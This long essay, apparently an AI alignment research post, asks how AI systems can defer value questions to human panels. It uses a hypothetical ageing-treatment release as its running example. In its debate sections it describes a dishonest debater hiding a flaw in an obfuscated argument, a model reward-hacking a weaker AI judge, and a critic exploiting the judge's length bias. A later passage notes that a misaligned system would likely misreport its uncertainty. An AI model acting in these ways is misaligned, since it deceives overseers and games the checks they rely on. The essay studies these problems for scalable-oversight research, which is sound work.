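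The pieces of a value question can be matters of judgment, since the purpose of asking people is to obtain their judgments. The pieces may not be easier to decide than the whole, though. "Is it worse to lose the treatment than never to have had it?" is much shorter than a release plan, but it may be just as hard to answer, and a panellist may want to know who loses the treatment and why before trying.

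### Following one branch of the argument

Debate lets people supervise a large tree of questions without answering all of them. In a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan, Beth Barnes, then a researcher at OpenAI, described debate as following a single path through the tree. Two AI systems argue about an answer, each attacking the weakest part of the other's case, until they reach a claim small enough for a person to check.

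Barnes used the example of choosing a holiday. Two models propose different destinations. The first objects that the person's passport will not be ready in time for the second's choice. The second replies that a faster passport service would cost less than the more expensive flight to the first's choice. The person now has to judge only that point, not every fact about both places. If the opponent has looked hard for a flaw and its best objection fails, the person has some reason to trust the parts of the argument they never saw.

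That depends on a capable opponent that is trying to win. Barnes said a single transcript proves little, because the opponent may have missed the best objection. The plan is to train the models on many debates, with the judge's verdicts as the reward, until honest answers win. Developers could also use rules that human debates lack. For example, they could save a copy of a debater from early in the argument and question it later, which makes it harder for the debater to change its story.

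Debate can bring out facts that a ten-page summary omits, even if the ageing panel doesn't know they are missing. If one system recommends selling the treatment, its opponent has a good reason to point out that people who stop taking it age very fast. The panellists would still have to judge how much this matters.

Barnes also described a kind of knowledge that debate extracts poorly. A model may rely on a rule of thumb that worked throughout its training, but nobody can check that it worked without going back through all the data. Similarly, a debater could report a translator's feel for a language but could not break it down into steps for a judge to check.

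A more basic difficulty is the obfuscated arguments problem. A dishonest debater can build a long argument containing a mistake that the opponent cannot find with a reasonable amount of work. The opponent may be sure that the conclusion is false and still not know which step to attack. If the argument has 1,000 steps and one is wrong, a step picked at random has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the wrong one. If the opponent misses the mistake, every checked step is sound, and the argument looks the same to the judge as an honest one.

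### Arguments that can survive a few mistakes

Recent work deals with this by restricting the arguments debaters may use. Jonah Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed one such set of rules in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). One AI, Alice, breaks a claim into parts. The other, Bob, estimates how likely each part is to be right, without having to find a flaw. Alice must choose a stable argument, one whose conclusion remains likely even if Bob is unsure about any single part.

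Their example is a change to a computer program. Alice has to provide enough tests that the code probably works even if Bob does not fully trust any single test. They prove that an honest Alice can always win if she has at least one stable argument whose parts she can solve, even if many unstable ones also exist. An honest Bob can win on average against a dishonest Alice, using about as much computing effort as she does. The rules reject an unstable argument even if its conclusion is true.

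*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) gives simpler rules with stronger guarantees. Alice breaks her claim into parts and says which of them are true. Bob can object that the argument is too sensitive to mistakes, and if he is right, Alice loses. If he doesn't object, he picks a part at random, by a method described below, and Alice has to break that part down in turn. This continues until one small claim is left for a person to judge.

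Suppose a claim is true if most of the published papers on a subject support it, and Alice says that two thirds of them do. If the claim is false, she must have misreported at least a sixth of all the papers as supportive. If Bob then checks one paper at random from her two thirds, he has at least a (1/6) ÷ (2/3) = 1/4 chance of picking a misreported one. But if Alice says that exactly 50 of 99 papers support the claim, a single misreported paper is enough to make it false, and Bob might have to check all 50 to find it.

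The general measure works as follows. Call a set of parts critical if reversing Alice's answers on all of them would reverse her conclusion. Give each part i a weight tᵢ, zero or more, so that the weights in every critical set add up to at least 1. The argument's sensitivity is the smallest total that achieves this:

ρ = min (t₁ + t₂ + … + tₙ)

Bob picks part i with probability tᵢ/ρ. If Alice's conclusion is false, the parts she answered wrongly form a critical set, so their weights tᵢ add up to at least 1. Bob therefore picks one of them with probability at least 1/ρ.

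| How the parts combine | Sensitivity ρ |
|---|---|
| Majority of 99 papers, 66 said to support the claim | about 4 |
| Majority of 99 papers, 50 said to support the claim | 50 |
| All 99 parts must be true | 99 |

If an argument has d levels and a sensitivity of ρ, one debate exposes a false claim with probability at least 1/ρᵈ. With three levels and a sensitivity of 4, the chance is at least 1 in 64. Repeating the debate 191 times raises it to at least 95%, and a person has to judge at most 191 small claims. A full three-level tree in which each claim splits into 99 parts has 970,299 small claims at the bottom.

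Unlike the 2025 rules, these rules protect against a false answer on each individual question, not only on average. Each debater also does best by being honest, whatever the other does. Li and colleagues prove that no method can do much better on this sort of problem if it learns about human judgment only by asking people questions. A much better method would have to use knowledge of how people reach their judgments, and nobody can write that knowledge out as definite rules when the judgments are about values.

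### Whether value questions are stable enough

When considerations simply add up, stability depends on how far ahead the best plan is. Suppose 20 local judgments go into comparing the oldest-first plan with the lottery, and a mistake in any of them would shift the comparison by 3 points. If the oldest-first plan leads by 30 points, it would take ten mistakes to remove the lead, and the sensitivity is 2. If it leads by 3 points, one mistake is enough, and the sensitivity is 20.

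The close case would fail a strict test, but a single mistake there would do little harm because the two plans would be about equally good. Instability is dangerous when a mistake can reverse the ruling by a wide margin, as the omission about people who stop the treatment did.

A few decisive points of this kind are manageable if the debaters know which they are. Suppose that, besides the 20 ordinary judgments with a lead of 30 points, three more could each reverse the ruling alone. The sensitivity rises from 2 to 5, and Bob checks the three decisive points more often. But a plan that could be rejected on any one of 50 conditions would have a sensitivity of at least 50. A debate with three levels like that might expose a false claim only once in 125,000 tries.

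So a value question can meet the condition if few considerations could overturn the ruling on their own. That seems plausible for a choice between two well-studied plans with a clear winner. It is less likely when considerations interact, because one answer, such as how tired the treatment leaves people, can change how much many of the others matter. Nobody appears to have measured how stable people's rulings on real value questions are. Organisers could start by asking panellists which single changes would make them switch plans, and counting the answers.

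Stability also does not guarantee that the parts are the right ones. The proofs assume that if Alice answers every part correctly, the agreed rule for combining her answers gives the correct conclusion. When the question is about a majority of published papers, people can easily verify the rule. For a release plan, the rule has to set how much fairness counts against speed, which is most of what the panel was supposed to decide. If Alice leaves out the people who must stop the treatment, every part she lists may still be true, and Bob cannot expose the omission by picking one of those parts. Someone has to reject the list itself, which requires seeing more of the whole question than any one part shows.

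The mathematics also assumes that human judgment always gives the same answer to the same small question. People whose answers depend on the order or wording of the questions do not meet this assumption. Where two plans are on a par, there may be no correct answer for the debaters to defend. And if different panellists answer the questions at the bottom of the tree, the discursive dilemma returns. Running a separate debate for each panellist would avoid that, but it would take 12 times as many debates. The panel could then vote on release knowing each member's result.

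Rejecting an unstable argument is a sensible precaution for computer code, because the old program usually keeps working. But if the panel rejects every argument for releasing the ageing treatment because each depends on one uncertain point, people who might have lived longer will die. The rules determine what happens when an argument fails. The panel still has to decide another value question, which is whether wrongly delaying the treatment is safer than wrongly releasing it.

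### A test of debate training

Most of these results are proofs about idealised debaters. But in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) used debate to train a real model on competition-style mathematics problems. The judge was a weaker AI model, not a person. In the ordinary version, the model wrote a solution and the judge decided whether it was right. The model soon learned to exploit the judge's mistakes, so its reward rose while its accuracy fell. In the debate version, a critic argued against each solution before the judge decided.

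Debate kept the judge reliable for much longer. With debate, the model's best accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% for a model trained with the correct answers, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between the other two. The researchers consider the steadier accuracy more useful than the higher peak, because developers without an answer key cannot tell when accuracy has started to fall.

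The experiment used the simplest form of debate, a solution followed by a critique, and did not test the rules for stable arguments. Kenton and colleagues list value judgments and tradeoffs among the tasks that most need such methods, but they chose mathematics because they could check the answers. On a value question, a rising reward could mean that the model was serving people better or that it was persuading them better, and the researchers would have no answer key to check which was true.

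The critic also exploited the judge's bias towards long answers. In early trials its critiques grew longer and longer, and it won almost every debate as a result. The researchers solved this by limiting critiques to between 50 and 150 words, but they acknowledge that such limits can keep a critic from making its point with enough nuance. A critic could explain in 150 words that a release plan omits one important fact, but it might need more to show that five reasonable rules together shut out the poor.

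## Questions that resist compression

Even a good author with plenty of time could not reduce some questions to human scale. The considerations may be too entangled to fit in any short list, or people may lack the concepts to understand the options. People's values may not yet favour any answer, or people may have to live through an option to know what it is worth. More reading time would overcome only some of these obstacles.

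### Entangled considerations

A question is entangled when no short list of separately weighted considerations predicts what a person would decide if they could consider every detail. Researchers can test for this by collecting many decisions and checking whether a method that can combine the details in any way predicts them better than a short list does.

*Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization* (Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths, 2019) compared a short list of 22 numbers with a neural network that had over 3,000, using about 15 million decisions from the Moral Machine. In this online experiment, people chose which of two groups of pedestrians a driverless car should kill. The groups combined 20 kinds of character, including girls, doctors, criminals and dogs, and some groups were crossing illegally. The short list gave each kind of character a fixed value and added penalties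 for swerving and for crossing illegally.

| Method | Choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Short list | 75.6% |
| Short list with added principles and interactions | 76.8% |
| Neural network | 76.8% |
| Most common answer to each dilemma | 80.4% |

The last row is an upper limit, because people disagreed about the same dilemmas. The short list came within 1.2 percentage points of the network, so most of these choices were not very entangled.

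But the average hid some large errors. Suppose a car will kill a person who is crossing illegally unless it swerves and kills an animal that is crossing legally. On the short list, the two penalties together outweighed the difference in value between the person and the animal. In one such dilemma, the list predicted that 70% of people would let the person die, but only 30% did. Agrawal and colleagues added a principle that humans come before animals, and then had to make an exception for criminals. A short list of the panel's priorities could also be right about most release plans and badly wrong about one.

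A further problem with written lists of principles is that whoever applies them fills in what they leave out. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) used a language model to extract a few principles from people's choices between chatbot answers, then checked how often a model that followed the principles made the same choices. With ordinary choices, the principles made little difference because the model already shared most people's tastes, so the researchers reversed every choice. GPT-4o agreed with 27% of the reversed choices without the principles and 66% with them, where guessing would give 50%. A test with five times as many examples gave 61% with the principles.

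Findeis and colleagues call such a list one possible lossy compression among others. Two lists might fit the panel's past rulings equally well but lead to different rulings on the next plan.

An organiser could ask panellists to rule on several dozen invented release plans, fit a short list to half of the rulings and use it to predict the rest. If the predictions are wrong mainly where certain features occur together, the question is probably entangled. If they are wrong everywhere, the panellists may be inconsistent, which the organiser could check by showing them some plans twice.

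This obstacle is practical, because the panellists' values may clearly favour one plan, which someone with more time or a larger working memory could find. A perfect summary would help if the choice between the plans depended on only a few interactions, but not if it depended on hundreds.

### Missing concepts

People lack the concepts for a question when they cannot understand what an option would do using ideas they have or could learn in the time available. Conitzer, in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, argues that this will happen if AI becomes far more intelligent than people in every respect. Such an AI would have options that people could not have imagined and that fit their concepts badly. No human can give an example of an option humans could not imagine, so Conitzer uses an analogy. Most of the chapter consists of seven invented memoirs by humans who serve ants.

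In the first memoir, humans spear anteaters and build bridges for the ants but never study disease, so they are helpless when the colonies start dying. In the second, the humans have more freedom and get deep satisfaction from killing anteaters, so they farm anteaters and release them next to the colonies. The ants could not have foreseen this, and nobody can explain it to them afterwards. In the third memoir, the humans learn in their spare time that a fungus is killing the ants, but they keep to their usual tasks.

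Other memoirs come closer to deferral. In one, humans may only pass on information. They can tell the ants where food is but cannot explain infection. In another, humans may act on their own theories, but only in ways the ants would recognise. They can lead an infected ant away from the colony but cannot develop an antifungal, and many colonies collapse. A system that needed people's informed approval for everything it did would face a similar limit.

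The last two memoirs give humans more freedom. In one, humans may do anything that doesn't change the ants' most important concepts, such as the ant hill. They settle other planets to defend the ants but cannot take any ants with them, because that would alter the hill. In the other, a Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences has given up asking the ants and tries to work out what they would want if they understood. It decides to send some ants into space at close to the speed of light, so that those ants can watch other colonies develop faster. Conitzer doubts that the Council's question is meaningful, because ants that could understand the choice would be very different from ants.

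The comparison with ants is least convincing where it treats human concepts as fixed. People, unlike ants, can learn new concepts, as they did with germs. Conitzer considers the possibility that AI will get only a little further than people. A talented person could then almost reach its understanding of one subject after a lifetime of study, and people could still contribute usefully to decisions. Conitzer sees no good reason to be confident of this, and points out that quantum physics remains hard to grasp intuitively after a century. The chapter also assumes that nobody enhances human brains.

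A chess experiment gives some evidence about what people can learn from a system that surpasses them. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) searched the chess system AlphaZero for concepts that did not appear in human games. Four grandmasters tried puzzles based on these concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions and then tried new puzzles. Their scores rose from 0% to 42%, 25% to 42%, 33% to 58% and 38% to 44%.

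Each score is based on only 12 or 16 puzzles, and the new puzzles may have been easier or harder than the old ones. The researchers had also kept only concepts that they could teach to another AI system. Even so, one grandmaster apparently failed to learn a concept that involved valuing space on the board above lost pieces. The results suggest that experts can pick up some unfamiliar concepts from examples, without anyone putting them into words. But these were some of the best players in the world, and they already knew that they wanted to win, whereas a new concept in ethics might change what people want.

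Organisers can teach a panel a concept with examples, then test whether the panel has learned it by asking about new cases. Panellists who can say what a plan would do in those cases have probably understood the concept. If they can't, the organisers won't know whether the concept is too hard for the panellists or was taught badly.

If people lack a concept that the question depends on but can learn it, the obstacle is practical, though they may need a longer text than an expert would. If no teaching would work, the obstacle is one of principle, at least for human minds as they are now, and even a perfect summary would be useless to them.

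### Unsettled values

A panel could fully understand every plan and still have values that favour none of them. The AI alignment researcher Stuart Armstrong calls situations "morally underdefined" when they lie outside people's moral experience and it is unclear how to judge them. In such a situation, unlike in a hard choice between two familiar careers, people have not yet worked out how their values apply.

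Armstrong's favourite example is Abraham Lincoln's position at the start of the American Civil War. The constitution seemed to rule out secession, but the question of whether a president could prevent it had never come up, and people had not decided. Lincoln's predecessor held that secession was illegal but that the federal government could not stop it. Lincoln claimed war powers to stop it. Each extended the existing precedents in a different direction.

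Armstrong imagines a technology that ends death by copying people's minds into computers, but copies them imperfectly. It might subtly change their personalities, or erase every memory more than a year old and leave only pictures and videos of those events. People have had no reason to decide how much of this they would accept in return for not dying. If they chose too quickly, they might discover a decisive objection only after the change.

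Machine learning systems often fail in conditions unlike those they were trained in, and Wei Dai suspects that human values do too. Those values may make sense only in a small range of situations and give more or less random answers elsewhere. AI could take people out of that range by giving them new powers faster than their moral thinking can develop. Even an AI sincerely trying to find out what people want most might come up with options or arguments that exploit flaws in their judgment.

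In the discussion that followed, another researcher replied that people can reason explicitly and notice when they are out of their depth. Such reasoning has worked well in conditions very different from those humans evolved in. Wei Dai agreed that reasoning and intuition can check each other, but pointed out that both may err in the same direction, for example when someone wants a conclusion to be true.

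Another commenter asked how values could be wrong by their own standard, and expected to feel indifferent between two completely alien situations rather than rank them at random. Wei Dai had no definite answer, but suggested that people apply their values to mental models of situations, so they cannot evaluate a situation that is too strange to model. On this view, missing concepts can leave values unsettled.

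Organisers could test whether people's values settle a question by giving several panels all the facts they ask for but presenting the relevant precedents in different orders. If each panel follows the precedent it heard first, and further discussion does not bring the panels closer together, their values probably do not settle the question. Agreement between the panels would be weaker evidence that their values do settle it, since panels can share a mistake.

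This obstacle is one of principle as long as the values remain unsettled. The formula for a summary's loss yields no result, and even a perfect summary could only make clear that the question is open and explain what each answer would commit people to. The panel would then be deciding what to value, much as Lincoln decided what the constitution allowed. People may have good reason to keep that decision for themselves, but an author may make it for them by mentioning only one precedent.

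### What people must live through

In *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting* (2015), the philosopher L. A. Paul argues that people cannot learn the value of some experiences from any description. Paul starts from Frank Jackson's thought experiment about Mary, a scientist who has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room. Mary knows every scientific fact about colour, but she learns something new when she first sees red. Before that, she cannot know whether seeing it will delight or frighten her.

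Paul calls an experience epistemically transformative if people can find out what it is like only by having it. It is personally transformative if it also changes what it is like to be them, perhaps by replacing their deepest preferences. Paul argues that having a first child is both for most people. On the usual account of rational choice, a person estimates the value and probability of each outcome and picks the option with the highest expected value. Someone who wants to base the decision on what parenthood would be like for them has no value to put into this calculation.

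*Transformative Experience* (Villiger 2024) reports that some philosophers think people can imagine parenthood fairly well from similar experiences, while others would rely on the testimony of parents. *Expecting the Unexpected* (Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa 2015) argues that people can estimate the value of experiences like parenthood in advance, so these choices pose no special difficulty. Villiger also cites a meta-analysis which found that people predict their feelings about transformative outcomes no worse than their feelings about familiar ones, though they may predict both badly.

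Paul later accepted that science can sometimes replace first-hand knowledge, if it shows very reliably how good or bad an outcome will be. For example, people can rationally refuse heroin without trying it. But Paul generally objects to relying on other people's reports, because the choice would no longer come from the person's own view of their future.

This objection matters less for a panel that decides on behalf of millions. Paul's argument mainly concerns a person's choice about their own life, and largely sets aside impersonal considerations such as the effect of another child on the environment. The panellists can judge whether a lottery is fair without knowing how it feels to be 130. But they need some idea of that feeling to judge how much the extra years are worth, and nobody can yet tell them. If someone starts the treatment at 40 and would otherwise have died at 85, their remaining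 45 years of ageing would take 90 years, so the first reports from such people at 130 would arrive 90 years after the release.

The change might also be too gradual for anyone to notice. Carel and Kidd (2019), in *Expanding transformative experience*, argue that many transformative experiences build up over time. Someone ten years into the treatment has aged five years, which may feel ordinary. Early reports could therefore be accurate and still reveal little about a very long life.

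When some people have already had an experience, researchers can compare their reports with other people's predictions. Villiger quotes a finding that people with serious conditions such as kidney failure or paraplegia consistently rate their well-being higher than healthy people do when they imagine having those conditions. A large and consistent gap suggests that descriptions of an experience leave out something important. It does not show whose rating should count, because illness may also have changed what the patients want from life.

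If Paul is right, no summary can convey what the experience is like, even in principle. The obstacle to making a good decision is more practical, because a perfect summary could include reliable reports from people who have lived through the experience, once there are any.

### A question that became decidable

Questions can become easier to decide when someone finds a new concept or measure. In 1950 analysts at RAND, a research organisation funded by the US Air Force, completed a plan for a first strike on the Soviet Union. *The Cold-War Origins of the Value of Statistical Life (VSL)* (Banzhaf, 2013) describes how the analysts compared more than 400,000 combinations of bombs and bombers to find the one that would do the most damage within fixed budgets of money and nuclear material. They saw no way to put a number on aircrews' lives, so they gave those lives no weight. Their plan was to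 fill the sky with cheap, vulnerable propeller planes, many of them decoys. This infuriated the Air Force's commanders, many of whom were former pilots.

RAND's economists then proposed to show commanders the cheapest plan for each level of casualties and let them choose. Some hoped to infer from such choices how much the Air Force would spend to save a life. Jack Carlson, a former fighter pilot, attempted this in a 1963 dissertation. He calculated that the Air Force's decision to develop an ejection capsule for one bomber implied a value of at least $1.17 million to $9 million per life, depending on the assumptions.

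In 1968 Thomas Schelling, who had supervised Carlson, changed the question. Asking what a life is worth seemed too "awesome" for an economist, so Schelling asked what people would pay to reduce their own small risk of death. Economists divide that payment by the reduction in risk to get the value of a statistical life:

value of a statistical life = payment ÷ reduction in risk

In Banzhaf's example, cleaner air in a city of a million people lowers each person's risk of early death by 1 in 500,000, so it should prevent two deaths. If each resident would pay $10 for this, the cleaner air is worth $10 million to the city, or $5 million per death prevented. This $5 million is called the value of a statistical life. Governments around the world now use such figures to decide whether measures like safer roads justify their cost.

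RAND's problem concerned commanders who send other people to their deaths, but Schelling's measure counted only what people would pay to protect themselves. Someone who would pay $10 to avoid a tiny risk might not accept any sum for certain death. What people would pay also depends on how much money they have. Nor did the measure settle whether everyone's life should count equally. In 2003 the US Environmental Protection Agency used a lower value for elderly people because they had fewer years left, and a public outcry, taken up in Congress, forced it to back down. Banzhaf concludes that Schelling hoped to avoid difficult moral questions but made them more complicated.

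The measure was still a large improvement on giving lives no weight. It works best for the small, widely shared risks that Schelling had in mind and is a poor guide to who should bear a large risk. So a new concept can make a question decidable partly by narrowing it, and the parts left out may cause problems decades later.

Questions can also become harder to compress. Calling someone "old" now indicates roughly how long they have lived, how frail they are and how soon they are likely to die. Someone who took the ageing treatment from age 30 to 90 would have lived 90 years, but their body would have aged only 60. A phrase like "the oldest first" would then be ambiguous, and so would many rules about pensions and retirement.

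### Sorting the ageing question

The release plan contains all four kinds of difficulty.

| Part of the question | Main obstacle | Would a perfect summary help? |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the oldest should come first, given the speed of production, the benefit to people over eighty and the age of the population | Entangled considerations | Yes, if a few interactions decide it |
| What "old" should mean when people age at different speeds | Missing concepts | Yes, if it teaches people the distinction |
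| What people who live to 130 owe younger people who are waiting for jobs, inheritances or room to have children | Unsettled values | Only by showing that the question is open |
| What it is like to live to 130, or to age very fast after stopping the treatment | Experience | Partly, once people who have lived through it can report on it |

Other parts are easy to summarize. A panellist who firmly believes that nobody should lose the treatment because they lost their job only needs to know which plans would let that happen.

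The choice between the sale, the lottery and the oldest-first plan mostly concerns the first years after release, so its main difficulty is probably entanglement. The unsettled questions matter more as people stay on the treatment for decades. A trial could produce reports on ageing fast within several years, but reports on life at 130 would take most of a century.

The obstacles can also overlap. What very old people owe the young may depend partly on whether they still enjoy their work and want to keep it, which nobody knows yet. The people who find out will have preferences partly shaped by a very long life. They may welcome a plan the panel would have rejected, and the panel would still have to decide whether their preferences should count for more than its own.

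## Ways to give people a say without a full summary

In everyday life, people often avoid a hard decision by making an easier one about how to handle it, such as adopting a rule, taking a small step or letting someone else choose. Sunstein (2023), in *Second-Order Decisions*, compares such strategies by the work they require and the mistakes they lead to, and concludes that none is best in every situation. The argument for compression, however, assumes that people have to rule on the question itself, and so concludes that a system can meaningfully defer only those questions that survive reduction.

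A deferral strategy succeeds if people's values shape the outcome. This could happen even if nobody can write a faithful summary of the full question. But under most strategies, people answer a different question, and they can get that one wrong too.

### Choosing a procedure

The ageing panel could choose a procedure for handing out the treatment, such as a yearly lottery or a decision by each region's elected council, and accept the result. According to Sunstein, rules take effort to write but make later decisions easy, so they work best when many similar decisions lie ahead and people need to plan. Both are true of a scarce treatment with millions of applicants. However, any rule gets some individual cases wrong. Officials could prevent some of these mistakes by making exceptions, but they would then have to examine more cases one by one.

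A procedure reduces the need for a summary only if people can choose it without knowing everything it will lead to. Barbera and Jackson (2000), in *Choosing How to Choose*, study how people's preferences between constitutions follow from the decisions each would produce. If the panellists think this way, they can't choose between a lottery and councils until they know who would get the treatment under each, so they would need the forty thousand pages again. They could first choose a procedure for choosing the procedure, but the same problem would arise. Lin (2015) describes this regress for decisions in general. In daily life people stop at some point, and the philosophical problem is to explain why stopping there is rational.

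The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock ended the regress by requiring unanimity, which would let a single panellist block every plan. Abramowitz and Mattei (2022), in *Social Mechanism Design*, think the fear of a regress is unfounded. They claim that people's preferences about rules have limited complexity and follow from a few principles, so hardly anyone would insist on a different type of voting rule at every level. They start from this assumption and do not test it on people.

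In their model, a procedure can settle a disagreement. Suppose seven panellists favour the lottery and five favour the oldest-first plan. If everyone cares only about the outcome, a majority vote produces a decision that seven people accept. If the other five instead accept whatever a majority decides, all 12 accept it, although nobody has changed their mind about the plans. But people can disagree just as sharply about procedures. The panel could require any number of votes from seven to 12 to approve a plan, which gives six possible thresholds. If each panellist cares only about the threshold and accepts just one of the six, even the most popular threshold might satisfy only two people.

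People also value some procedures for features they can see in advance. *Rules Before Oracles* (2026) gives the example of the secret ballot, which prevents anyone from auditing an individual's vote. Its defenders put secrecy first and accept the drawbacks, without claiming that it measures preferences more accurately than open voting. The paper takes the same approach to choosing which arguments people see in a deliberative poll, where they discuss an issue before giving their views. It favors an explicit rule over a trained model, then measures how much is lost by using the rule.

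The ageing panel could adopt a rule for what its summary must include. The rule might require the most serious harm in every forecast, however unlikely, and every region's strongest objection to each plan. Panellists can judge such a rule without reading the forecasts, and a summary written under it might well have included the danger of stopping the treatment.

Visible features can mislead, though. Suppose the lottery gives every applicant who has not yet won a 1% chance each year. Someone who would otherwise live ten more years has a 1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 10% chance of ever winning, while someone with 55 years left has a 1 − 0.99⁵⁵ ≈ 42% chance. A panellist who chose the lottery because it seemed to treat everyone equally might change their mind after learning this.

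The warning about lifetime chances takes only a sentence or two. The panel needs to know a few of the lottery's effects, but not who would win or most of what the forecasts contain. So the procedural question can be much smaller than the original one, though someone still has to work out which effects would matter to the panellists.

Barbera and Jackson call a constitution self-stable if people voting under its own rules would not change it. Passing this test gives organisers little reassurance that the panel's values support a rule, because a rule can pass by being hard to change. If amendments need nine of the 12 votes, a rule that eight panellists dislike will survive.

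### Learning from small trials

Panellists could also learn from experience. Governments might run the lottery in one region and the oldest-first plan in another, with 1,000 people receiving the treatment in each, and let residents ask for changes after three years. Small steps suit decisions that could have large unintended consequences. Sunstein compares them to a couple living together before deciding whether to marry. In computer experiments by the psychologist Dietrich Dörner, participants tried to solve a simulated region's problems with measures such as drilling wells or improving the care of cattle. Most eventually caused a calamity because they missed the wider effects of their actions. The few who succeeded took small, reversible steps.

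Trials partly avoid the need for a summary. Residents find out what a lottery is like by living with one, so they can object to it even if they can't explain what feels wrong. But they know only the plan in their own region, so they need a report to compare it with the other. The panel needs a report on both. This should be easier to write than a summary of the forecasts, because it covers fewer people and describes what has already happened.

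The ageing trial would not be fully reversible, because anyone who stopped the treatment would age very fast. Plaut, in *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, distinguishes irreversible errors from irreparable ones, since people can adequately repair some errors they cannot reverse. Governments could guarantee the volunteers a lifelong supply, which would spare them the harm of stopping. Governments would then have to keep making the treatment for decades, even if they decided against a wider release.

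Small trials also miss rare effects. If none of 1,000 volunteers suffers a certain harm, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3%, because at that rate a trial of this size would find no cases about 5% of the time. If 50 million people later took the treatment, a 0.3% rate would mean harm to 150,000 of them.

Some effects are too slow for a trial. Three years of treatment would show whether people feel tired, but not how they would feel about life at 130. Other effects appear only on a large scale. A thousand people who draw their pensions for longer will not bankrupt a pension fund or noticeably reduce the number of jobs open to the young. Governments could forecast these effects, but people would have to rely on a summary again.

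The treatment might also change the values of the people who judge it. If nine in ten volunteers want to continue after three years, they may have discovered that a longer life is good, or they may fear what would happen if they stopped. Organisers could ask the volunteers what they would have chosen if they could have stopped safely. They could also record everyone's views before the trial and compare them with the later answers. This would show whether people had changed their minds, but not which answers should count.

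Sunstein warns that small steps leave the status quo in place for the time being, so they can allow an injustice to continue. Many small steps can also add up to a harm that nobody chose, just as each cigarette may seem worth smoking to someone who ends up ill. If 1% more of the population started the treatment every year, no single expansion would look dangerous, but after 30 years nearly a third could depend on it. Panellists would therefore need to set a limit in advance, and expansion would stop there until someone had considered the total effect.

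### Acting only where a good summary exists

Even if value questions must be summarised before people can decide them, a system could act only on the parts it can summarise faithfully. For the rest, it would ask for help, wait or take a safe default action. Benjamin Plaut, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, proposes a similar policy for AI systems in unfamiliar situations. In one of his examples, a robot learns to make coffee on a surface that is otherwise always empty. If a vase later appears there, nothing in the robot's training shows whether breaking it would be good, bad or neutral. Plaut wants the robot to notice that the situation is new, ask a person for help and act cautiously until it arrives.

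The evidence on whether AI agents can notice unfamiliar situations is discouraging. In one experiment, an agent learned to play a video game in which it had to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. By the end of training, it succeeded about 95% of the time. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the right-hand wall. Plaut and colleagues then let the agent hand control to an expert, but several sophisticated methods for detecting unfamiliar situations did no better than asking for help at random.

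Two simpler methods worked best. In one, the agent asked when it didn't assign any action a high enough probability. In the other, it had a fixed chance of asking at each step, so the longer a level took, the more likely it was to have asked. Plaut points out that this worked only because going to the wall does no harm in the game.

A change in a value question can be just as hard to notice. Once people age at different speeds, for example, a system could keep applying the rule "the oldest first" without any sign that it should ask what people now mean by "oldest".

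Language models were better at stopping when they were told they could. In 2025 experiments that Plaut describes, 12 models each did 144 simulated tasks using software tools, and another language model scored the results from 0 to 3 for safety and for helpfulness. Telling the models that they could quit raised the average safety score by 0.17 and lowered helpfulness by 0.01. A prompt that specified when they must quit, such as when they could not rule out negative consequences, raised safety by 0.40 and lowered helpfulness by 0.03. The researchers did not test a prompt that only asked the models to be careful, so the option of quitting may not explain the whole gain.

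Plaut and colleagues have also proved that an agent can learn safely by asking a mentor for help, even where errors can't be undone. Over time, the agent's average performance approaches the mentor's, and it asks for help less and less often. The proof assumes that the agent can measure exactly how similar two situations are, that what it learns in one situation carries over to similar ones, and that the mentor can show it what to do. If the mentor is a panel that rules from a misleading summary, the agent will learn to perform as well as the misled panel.

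Sometimes an AI cannot ask people at all. Carlsmith's *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* gives three reasons: people may be unable to understand the case, there may be no time, or the AI's explanation of the question may determine the answer. In the third case, the AI might know that people would answer differently depending on how it explained the choice.

Before showing the panel a summary, the system could write several honest versions and predict the panel's ruling on each. If the predictions differ, the system should not act on a ruling from any single version. It could instead show the panel all the versions or leave the plan on hold. This requires good predictions and a system that reports them honestly. Plaut accepts that a misaligned system would probably misreport its uncertainty, and presents the approach as part of training a system to be aligned rather than as a way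 to detect a misaligned one.

If people cannot answer a question even with help, the fallback determines what happens. In Plaut's model of an agent with no mentor, declining to act always earns zero, while acting could earn something or lose a great deal. The agent therefore explores only situations close to familiar ones. But waiting does harm in the ageing panel's case, because people die who could have lived longer.

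Suppose releasing the treatment now has a 95% chance of adding 30 million years of life and a 5% chance of taking away 400 million. Waiting a year would reduce the possible gain to 28 million.

| Choice | Expected gain, million years of life |
|---|---|
| Release now | 0.95 × 30 − 0.05 × 400 = 8.5 |
| Wait a year, learn whether it is safe, and release it only if so | 0.95 × 28 = 26.6 |
| Wait a year, learn nothing, and release it anyway | 0.95 × 28 − 0.05 × 400 = 6.6 |
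| Never release | 0 |

With these numbers, waiting is worthwhile only if it gives people a good enough chance of learning something. A year of trials might do that, but simply holding the plan back for a year would not. Repeated delays could also mean that the treatment is never released, even though nobody decided that.

The table treats a year lost to harm as equal to a year lost to delay. Some panellists may think it worse to cause a death than to fail to prevent one, and so prefer to wait even when the expected gain favours release. Others may think the opposite about people who are already dying. Caution is therefore consistent with deferral only if people choose the fallback. The panel could choose it in advance, for example by setting how long the system may hold back a plan and who must review the delay. Choosing the fallback is a smaller question than how to release the treatment,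 but still a value question.

### More time, training and help

Organisers could instead bring more questions within people's reach by paying them to spend longer on each one. The panel had a week to decide how to release the treatment. At 40 pages an hour, reading forty thousand pages would take 1,000 hours, or 25 working weeks. Paying 12 people £30 an hour for that time would cost £360,000, which is very little compared with the £9 billion release budget. Sunstein accepts that a decision as important as starting a war may justify a lot of deliberation beforehand and at the time, and the ageing treatment seems important enough too.

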